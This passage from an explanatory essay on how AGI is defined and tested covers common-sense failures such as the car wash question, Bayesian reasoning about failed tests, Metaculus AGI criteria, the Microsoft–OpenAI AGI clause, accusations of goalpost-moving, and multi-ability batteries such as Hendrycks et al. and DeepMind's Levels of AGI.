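The model was right 17 times out of 20 when the instructions instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. In those 17 answers it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the other three as getting the person there. Jo also followed up each wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. In the trials without instructions, the model then corrected itself 19 times out of 20, though this question nearly reveals the answer.

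*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up in March, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question. Every prompt included the four-step instruction, and only the text around it changed.

| Text around the four steps | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Long prompt from an interview-coaching app, with one job candidate's profile | 0 |
| The same long prompt, with a different candidate's profile | 6 |
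| A prompt of about ten lines, consisting mostly of the four steps | 20 |

Jo then ran the short prompt another 100 times, and the model was right every time. The long prompt included advice such as "Lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model commit to an answer before working through the steps. In a separate trial with the app, the model began by recommending walking, went through the four steps, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, because written steps can only help with an answer that comes after them. But the long and short prompts differed in dozens of ways, and Jo didn't try removing only that piece of advice. The explanation also doesn't account for why changing the candidate's profile made a difference.

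These results cast doubt on the premise that a system "can't do" a task. Someone who saw only the first row would say that Sonnet 4.6 couldn't answer the car wash question, and someone who saw only the last would say that it always could. Still, a sensible person would give the same answer whichever job candidate you had just described to them, so being this easily thrown off is also a weakness, though a different one from lacking the ability.

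*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 1,145 questions. In each one, the user asks for help with a plan that can't work and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. For example, the user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay for something with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't help with the plan as though it could work. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the time, and eight of the others passed less than 30 percent. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

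These figures are a poor guide to how often people run into such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tested each question on a strong model, rewrote those it handled too easily, and kept the ones it got wrong. All 12 models are also older than the leading ones released in the autumn.

In some failures, a model pointed out that the plan couldn't work and then helped with it anyway. Wu and colleagues took cases like this from four models and asked about the same facts without the misleading story. The models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the common sense they need but don't apply it. This conclusion was almost bound to be true for these cases, because the models had already mentioned the problem. It is less clear for the answers that never mentioned it, which made up between 29 and 60 percent of each model's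 total.

### When a small failure matters everywhere

Sceptics can accept that every intelligence has blind spots and still object that some failures are signs of a weakness that matters in every kind of work. For example, a doctor who never checks whether she has the right patient is dangerous however much she knows, while one who forgets a single drug's name has a gap in her knowledge.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes this case in detail. The "dark matter" is mental activity that shapes what people do but leaves little trace in the text and images they produce, so models trained on that data hardly learn it. It includes common sense, understanding other people, and *metacognition*, which means keeping track of how well you are doing and changing your approach when something is wrong.

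Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a small web app for practising chess, with three positions in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with pieces that a user could drag, but the chess positions were usually impossible. The programs already included a chess library that could have checked them. When Mineault and colleagues told Anthropic's coding tool about the errors, it kept trying the same approach. They argue that a novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would at least have checked that the app was usable for practice.

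They also have statistical evidence. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, and a system gets each one right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then

$$p^n$$

A system that is 99 percent reliable at each step and can't fix its mistakes would complete a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. One that notices and fixes its mistakes would do better on long tasks. To look for such recovery, Mineault and colleagues compared the length of task that a system completes 50 percent of the time with the length it completes 80 percent of the time. Without recovery, the first should be about 3 times the second. The ratio is about 5 for models since GPT-4 and about 25 for people.

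Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved mainly by making fewer mistakes at each step, and that they still recover from them much less well than people do. This evidence is indirect, since other things could affect the ratio and the human figure comes from one set of software tasks. But it fits Epoch's observation that models relied on their first attempts.

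Mineault and colleagues' list of missing abilities is already somewhat out of date. It includes cognitive flexibility, partly because models struggled with the ARC puzzles, but Astra got a nearly perfect score on them a month after the paper came out. The researchers also expected developers to fix the chess app, but think the fault it illustrates will turn up elsewhere.

Marcus set out a similar standard in 2023, in reply to Shane Legg's prediction that machines would soon beat typical people at nearly all mental tasks. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic. An AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. By this standard, the miscount in "strawberry" was the smaller part of the failure. A model that replied that it couldn't see the letters and had better spell the word out first would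 have shown exactly the judgement that Marcus wanted. (People are often confidently wrong too, so a fair version of the standard would require about as much self-knowledge as people have, which is roughly how Marcus had defined AGI the year before.)

Melanie Mitchell gives reasons both to discount a failed test and to take it seriously. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she distinguishes *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do when tested. A student who freezes in an exam may perform badly despite being competent, so failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing. But she also thinks that AI researchers celebrate their positive results and explain away the negative ones, even though the kinds of mistakes a system makes are often the best clue to how it works. She gives the example of a chatbot that writes a coherent short story and then answers questions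 about it incorrectly. This seems more than a harmless blind spot, because almost any job requires keeping track of what you have just written.

### Telling a quirk from a defect

Researchers can investigate whether a failure is a local quirk or a sign of a general defect. The table gives four ways to do so.

| What to try | Suggests a local quirk | Suggests a general defect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the details of the question | The failure mostly disappears | The failure persists |
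| Remove the suspected obstacle | The system succeeds | Little changes |
| Ask the system to check its answer, without a hint | It finds the mistake | It repeats or defends the mistake |
| Look for the same kind of mistake in unrelated tasks | It is rare | It is common |

By these standards, miscounting letters is mostly a quirk. Separating the letters and letting a model count step by step removes most of the errors, and few other tasks depend on knowing how a word is spelled. The confident wrong answers are more worrying, because overconfidence can cause trouble in any task.

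The car wash mistake looks more like a general defect. It persists when the setting changes to an umbrella shop or a bank, and Wu and colleagues found that models that were better at reasoning in general also tended to be better at avoiding the traps. But even a general defect can be easy to reduce. When they added a single instruction to check first whether the plan was possible, scores rose substantially in both models they tested. An employee shouldn't need that instruction, but a company can add it to every prompt.

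The last row of the table is the most important because it covers whether the failure predicts anything. A good study would test many systems on a small question and check whether those that got it wrong also did worse at real work than others with similar benchmark scores. Nobody seems to have done this for the strawberry or car wash questions. A study done now would have to use new questions, because the famous ones are no longer a fair test.

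### What a failure does to the odds

Suppose that you think there is a 50 percent chance that a system is generally intelligent, which the formula below calls $G$. The system then fails a small test. From experience with other systems, you believe that 60 percent of generally intelligent systems would pass this test and 40 percent of other systems would. Failures would therefore occur in 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, and Bayes' rule gives

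$$P(G\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.4\times 0.5}{0.4\times 0.5+0.6\times 0.5}=0.4$$

The failure lowers your estimate from 50 percent to 40 percent, which is a real change but far from a disproof. The table gives the results for this test and three others. All the numbers are invented, and every estimate starts at 50 percent.

| Test | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
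|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Small test, after developers train for it | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard test | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Test that almost every general system passes | 99% | 40% | 71% | 2% |

Once developers have trained every system on the small test, the result isn't evidence either way, because generally intelligent systems and other systems pass equally often. Passing the hard test is very strong evidence of general intelligence, because almost no other system could pass. But failing it lowers the estimated probability that a system is generally intelligent only to about 41 percent, because most generally intelligent systems would fail too. The Seagull Test is an extreme example of this imbalance.

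Failure is nearly decisive only on the last test, because generally intelligent systems almost never fail it. People who treat miscounting the letters in "strawberry" as proof that a system isn't an AGI are in effect assuming that letter counting belongs in that row. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument gives a reason to doubt this. The 99 percent figure would come from experience with humans, and an intelligence that works differently might fail much more often. Mineault and colleagues could reply that a test of whether a system notices its own mistakes belongs in that row, or close to it, since any kind of intelligence would need that ability for long tasks.

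Several failures can add up if the tests are unrelated. If a system failed five such small tests, each with the 60 and 40 percent pass rates from the first row, the estimate would drop from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry", "cranberry" and three other words is probably the same failure five times, so it should lower the estimate only a little more than miscounting the letters in one word.

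## How the verdict changes with the test in forecasts, contracts and public argument

Nobody loses anything if a made-up percentage is wrong, but forecasters and lawyers have a harder job because they must write a test in advance and then abide by its wording. Two forecasting questions and one very large contract show how much can depend on that wording.

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into a single estimate. In two separate questions, its users forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will appear. To qualify under either question, a single system must do four things.

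To settle the weak question, a system has to:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that last took place in 2019
- score at least 90 percent on pronoun puzzles like Winograd's sentence about the committee and the parade permit
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
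- learn the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge from what appears on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Matthew Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder tasks for the strong question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site that uses play money, gives them in full. The system has to:

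- pass a two-hour *adversarial* Turing test, in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car from 1979, using a suitable robot body and written instructions
- average 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject
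- solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The system also has to be "unified", which is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to report on its progress while building the car. The two-hour conversation is much closer to the probing Dennett had in mind than the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 passed for human.

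According to the criteria, at least some humans could complete all these tasks. Some people could probably do each task separately, but it is doubtful that any one person could do all four, since few people know both law and virology well enough for the exam. The strong question requires more than an ordinary human could do, though far less than the duplication test does.

The estimates on Metaculus have moved a good deal in about a year. The table gives the median forecasts.

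| Date of the estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The strong question was still open in late 2026, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave an estimate of 15 April 2030, about three and a half years earlier than in October 2025. The estimate for the weak question moved later, then returned almost to where it started. One explanation is that most of the weak criteria were already within reach, so general progress in AI made little difference to the date.

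The medians look more precise than they are. In the most recent pair, the middle half of the weak forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029, and the middle half of the strong forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

A third Metaculus question is about how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and the median answer was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Far fewer people answered the third question, and adding medians is a crude method. Still, the order is strange, and it is possible only because a "general AI" has to be able to build a model Ferrari, while a superintelligence might not have to.

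### How one criterion delays a yes

When a question requires several achievements, its answer is the date of the slowest. If one system meets the four criteria at times $T_1$ to $T_4$, the question resolves at

$$T=\max(T_1,T_2,T_3,T_4)$$

The date would be 2031 whether a system met three of the criteria in 2025 and the fourth in 2031, or met all four for the first time in 2031. The date therefore doesn't show how close the system came before then.

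For the weak question, the slowest criterion to be met seems to be Montezuma's Revenge. It was a sensible choice at the time because the player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero. Later programs did well, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play. Then AI became much more general by learning from text, and the companies doing this had little reason to work on one old game.

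*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's web-browsing agent, considers the weak question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says the game is why it remains open. Its examples from that year are GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned 57 Atari games. But GPT-3 only wrote text and Agent57 only played games, so neither was the single system the question requires.

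In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun puzzles to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Those are again three different systems, although a newer model could probably do all three. The SAT result is open to challenge because, if a model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams. A lenient referee could accept the result and say that only the game is left. A strict one could count the SAT criterion as unmet too, and add that it may never be met by any model trained in the usual way.

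The exam in the strong question has a similar problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they sampled, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the required 75 percent, while one that had memorised the key would pass.

Refusals could delay a yes in the same way. Suppose that a model gets 95 percent in all 57 subjects, but then its developer, worried about biological weapons, makes it decline 30 percent of the virology questions. Its virology score falls to

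$$0.7\times 95\%=66.5\%$$

which is a fail. Its average over all subjects drops by only half a point, to 94.5 percent. The model knows exactly as much virology as before. A refusal could also give a system away in the Turing test. A judge could ask for something that chatbots commonly decline, or ask sincerely whether the other party is an AI, and a developer might well want the model to answer truthfully. The question asks whether a system is "able" to pass, so a referee could choose to overlook refusals, but a public demonstration would still have to come from a model that was willing to pretend.

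Barnett's rules leave room for judgement. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" doesn't count as such a statement, because he didn't say Astra could do the four tasks.

Some people think the strong question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that settles Barnett's question will deserve to be called AGI, and a handful of traders put the chance that it won't at 76 percent. The Manifold question's creator will decide by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI. Metaculus has also asked whether OpenAI would *claim* that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. That was easy to settle (it didn't), but the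 answer is better evidence about OpenAI's publicity than about GPT-5.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, which meant that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI was reached (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Willison points out that two companies signing such a contract need a more concrete definition.

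In December 2024 The Information reported on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the standard in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the extra condition probably put AGI, as the contract defined it, many years away.

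Profit is at least something that accountants can measure, but it is a poor sign of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, largely by selling advertisements. If profit were a sufficient condition, a good search engine would be an AGI. As a necessary condition it has the opposite fault. Competition might force OpenAI to sell a system that could do every human job for little more than the cost of running it, and the system might then never earn $100 billion. (The reported wording refers to the "ability" to generate the profits, which would have given lawyers plenty to argue about.)

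On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to other developers, would last until AGI.
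- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

Microsoft's basic licence to models and products no longer depended on AGI. It would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. These terms reduced the effect of a verdict, but Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, still expected one to cause major changes in how the companies shared technology and revenue.

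Both chief executives had recently played down AGI, the concept the contract relied on. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had been dismissive in February of companies awarding themselves AGI milestones. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when they got there.

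On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies amended the agreement on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

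Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right for the payments and the exclusive licence, but it is less certain for Microsoft's access to research methods, because the April announcement mentions neither those methods nor the panel. The companies don't seem to have announced any further change by early December 2026.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites The Information's report of the cap and an estimate that it could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Together, those figures imply that without the cap OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion if nobody verified AGI first. The payments stayed the same when Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived. If OpenAI had officially declared this a year after signing the October terms, and those terms had still been in force, a group of experts would have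 had to decide whether it was true.

### What the panel could have measured

The October announcement doesn't say who would sit on the panel or what they would look at. If the contract still defined AGI partly by profit, the panel might have needed accountants as much as computer scientists, and the rest of the definition would have been harder to apply than the part about profit.

The panel could have run a trial to find out whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The panel would have listed the kinds of paid work, picked typical tasks from each, given them to both the system and experienced workers, and had graders compare the results without knowing which were the system's. Epoch AI did something like this with a few tasks from its own office. A trial covering the whole economy would have been enormous, and the panel would first have had to decide what "most"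 meant.

If office work made up 40 percent of all working hours but 60 percent of all wages, a system that beat people at all of the office work and none of the rest would beat them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. Although these numbers are invented, choosing between the two measures is a real problem.

| How the panel counts "most" | Work at which the system wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
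| By hours worked | 40% | Not AGI |
| By wages paid | 60% | AGI |

The experts could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about the verdict, because they would also have had to decide which workers to use for comparison, how much the system could spend on each task, and whether a person could step in when it got stuck. Majumdar wants people to specify these conditions before they claim AGI, but each side would have had a financial reason to specify them differently. OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict, which would have ended its payments, and Microsoft would have gained from a late one.

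An independent panel is a sensible way to deal with such a conflict of interest, but it doesn't supply the missing definition. Courts can apply vague words like "reasonable" because judges can look at thousands of earlier cases, and there are no earlier cases of AGI. The panel would also have had nothing to do until OpenAI declared AGI. The April amendment avoided these problems by using a date and a sum of money, which both companies can check without defining intelligence.

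### Who moved the goalposts

In public argument there is usually no agreed wording at all, so each side can accuse the other of changing the test.

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described a chorus of critics who responded to each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The commenter who said in 2024 that language models "are not AI" is a recent example. In 1990, hardly anyone would have denied that a program that could write an essay on request was AI.

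Shane Legg is among the AI researchers who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. They argue that many people would have called today's chatbots AGI if they had seen them fifteen years ago, but that sceptics now look for something the chatbots still can't do and say AGI requires it.

The charge that sceptics move the goalposts has some merit, but it often treats them as one person. Suppose ten people each have a fixed test for AGI, ranging from easy to very hard. As machines pass the easier tests, the people who set them stop objecting, and the remaining objections come from people with harder tests. The sceptics as a group then seem to keep demanding more, although nobody has changed their test. To show that someone has moved the goalposts, you need two statements by the same person.

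Gary Marcus makes the opposite charge, that AI companies have lowered the standard so that they can say they have met it. He wrote down his own standard early. In 2022 he listed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that no AI would manage three of them by the end of 2029.

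Some of the record supports Marcus. Most of the field dropped physical work from its idea of AGI, and Brockman declared AGI without showing that Astra met the standard in OpenAI's own charter. Latent Space reports that at the same launch Pachocki called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted, which is a more modest description. But many people have also raised the bar by using "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Legg and Marcus can both be right, because they are complaining about different people.

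Neither charge is fair when someone has simply learned that a test was worse than it looked. They would be moving the goalposts if they changed what "generally intelligent" means, but they have only found that narrow systems pass the test more often than expected.

| Case | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter gives up chess as a sign of thought | He saw that fast search could replace human judgement | Discovery about the test |
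| The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its grid puzzles | Practice on similar puzzles turned out to raise scores | Discovery about the test |
| Researchers drop physical work from AGI | Robotics progressed slowly | Lower standard |
| People use "AGI" to mean superintelligence | The word came to suggest something beyond human level | Higher standard |

People rarely say which of the two they are doing, and it is easy to present a change of standard as a discovery. One check is whether the reason for rejecting a test would have been a good one before any machine passed. The objection that a computer could win at chess by examining millions of positions would have been good in 1958. The objection that a result doesn't count because the machine is "only a program" would rule out every possible machine, so a person who makes it would not have accepted any test. Another check is whether the reason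 would also disqualify people. For example, if studying old exam papers makes a model's exam result worthless, it makes many human diplomas worthless too.

The Turing test is a harder case. After GPT-4.5 passed, many people said that five minutes was too short. That could be an excuse, but Dennett had complained about weakened versions of the test in 1985, and Barnett had asked for two hours and hostile judges in 2020. There was also new evidence, since ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o in the same experiment. Someone who had accepted the five-minute test until a machine passed it could cite that result as a reason for changing their mind. They should then accept the longer test if a machine passes it, unless they learn something new about that test too.

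Marcus's reaction to Astra doesn't fit the AI effect very well. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes him as finding the result vindicating because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had urged the field to take for nearly a decade. A sceptic showing the AI effect would have decided that such models were never important.

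## Definitions built on many tasks, levels or speed of learning

Gary Marcus has also tried to set a fixed standard for AGI. In October 2025 he and 32 co-authors published a definition with a long list of tasks and a rule for scoring them. A set of tests like this, which covers different abilities and has a stated rule for combining the scores, is called a *battery*. Other researchers have proposed defining AGI by levels of ability, by how efficiently a system learns, or by tasks kept secret until the test. Somebody still has to choose the tasks for all of these definitions.

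### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper's test draws on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory task usually do well at others, it makes sense to treat memory as one broad ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts human abilities in this way, and most major intelligence tests follow it.

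Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a tenth of the total score. The table shows how many percentage points two OpenAI models scored.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
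| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
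| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An examiner works through the narrower skills within each ability. A system gets full marks in science if it earns top scores on the American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Common sense requires more than 85 percent on one existing benchmark and more than 80 percent on another. Many other skills have only a description and some sample questions, and the examiner has to judge the answers.

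The zeros for storing memories are the most striking result. GPT-5 could work with a long document during a conversation, but it didn't reliably remember anything the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They call very long prompts and web searches "capability contortions", which use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

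In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores for only these two models, and no later scores seem to have appeared. The 57 percent score is therefore for a model released in August 2025, not for the leading models of late 2026.

This battery also includes letter counting, with a sample question about how many r's are in "raspberry". The question tests the recognition of letters and words, a skill worth 1 percent of the total. GPT-4 got no marks for that skill and GPT-5 got full marks, although users had caught ChatGPT counting three b's in "blueberry" soon after GPT-5 came out.

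One percent seems about the right weight for a quirk, but Hendrycks and colleagues call a system an AGI only if it scores 100 percent. Taken literally, this means a system that failed only on letters would score 99 percent and not be an AGI. Every item on the list is therefore necessary for AGI, much as under Kamradt's rule.

### Complaints about the questions and the human template

One critic gave the model DeepSeek some of the sample questions about films and pictures, but not the films or pictures themselves. It still answered one of the film questions correctly in two of three attempts. A question is a poor test of vision if its wording gives away the answer. The critic also estimated that about 30 percent of the sample problems came from published Advanced Placement exams roughly a decade old, which are almost certainly in a language model's training data.

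Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say their examples don't cover every task, and that examiners should reword questions to catch memorised answers. This is a reasonable defence against training to the test, but it makes the result depend more on the examiner. They accept that different people may score the same system differently. That would be tolerable in research but not in a contract like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI.

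Another critic objected to the human template. Suppose an AI consists of four parts, each about as clever as a wolf, which together think as well as a person. An examiner who tested the parts separately would conclude that it wasn't an AGI. The critic thinks Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar mistake when they count web search as a workaround but let a model reason in writing, which could also use one ability to make up for another. Their rules on tools do vary, since they switch search off for questions about common sense but allow it for questions about current affairs.

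Some items seem to be on the list only because people can do them. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth 1 percent, the same as recognising letters. A deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for hearing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that makes a broader complaint. The article argues that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, years after researchers largely abandoned the test.

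Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to start from human abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that a few questions can measure a whole ability in a machine. The theory groups skills that tend to go together in people. GPT-5 already breaks this pattern, because it gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering things from the day before, which no healthy adult does. Even within a single ability, a machine may have some of the skills that go together in people and lack others.

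### What happens when the scores are combined

Even if everyone accepted the ten abilities, they would still have to agree on how to combine the scores. Suppose that system A scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while system B scores 80 on all ten. (The geometric mean in the table multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.)

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher score |
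|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 80 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 80 | B |
| The tenth ability alone | 0 | 80 | B |
| Any other ability alone | 100 | 80 | A |

A person could make either A or B win by choosing whether to compare average scores, which favor A, or lowest scores, which favor B. With a single-task test, a person can get either result by choosing the task.

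The best rule depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. If the job consists of answering emails and the tenth ability is hearing, A is the better worker and the average gives the right ranking. But if the tenth ability is storing memories, A will forget by the next morning everything its colleagues taught it, and ranking by the lowest score is more accurate.

Hendrycks and colleagues are aware of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system with 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories, like system A, would be badly impaired. They still add up the scores, but recommend publishing the whole ability profile alongside the total. Their verdict on AGI doesn't depend on the choice of rule, because the average, the geometric mean and the lowest score all reach 100 only when every ability does. The choice does affect how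 progress is measured, and who passes if the pass mark is below 100.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a stricter rule than the average. Fourati uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$, where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores on $n$ abilities:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ goes towards minus infinity. Fourati calculates the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages them, which gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. (Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58 percent, one point above the original figure.)

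This penalises lopsided profiles, as intended, but the result is very sensitive to scores near zero. The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 0, because it scores 0 on storing memories. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16. Replacing the zero with 1 percent would give about 39, although the two scores hardly differ in practice. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent on storing memories. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to roughly 55.

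Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 70 percent on reasoning about new problems but zero on one small part of it, working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within that ability, the 70 percent drops to 19 or 5 percent, depending on the weights. Almost any system or person will score zero on something in a long enough list of narrow skills. If letter counting were listed as a separate ability, a model that always miscounted would score zero overall under the lowest-score rule.

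### Levels of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's researchers have tried to avoid a single dividing line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it or whether it is conscious.
- Measure both how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them.
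- Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
- Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to grade.
- Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle would rule out the $100 billion profit test, because a system can't earn a profit until a company sells its services. The third would remove the physical work in a kitchen from Wozniak's coffee test.

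Morris and colleagues then sort systems by performance and breadth. The examples are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator | A service that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
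| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (superintelligence) |

With these levels, people who define AGI differently can stop arguing about the word. The view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs fits level 1, and Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to level 4. They think level 2 is closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

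The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For instance, they compare an AI's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults. Nobody can duplicate a strawberry, so the duplication test has no comparison group. Morris and colleagues mention tasks that no human can do, such as talking to animals, only when discussing superintelligence, and the duplication test would belong in that category.

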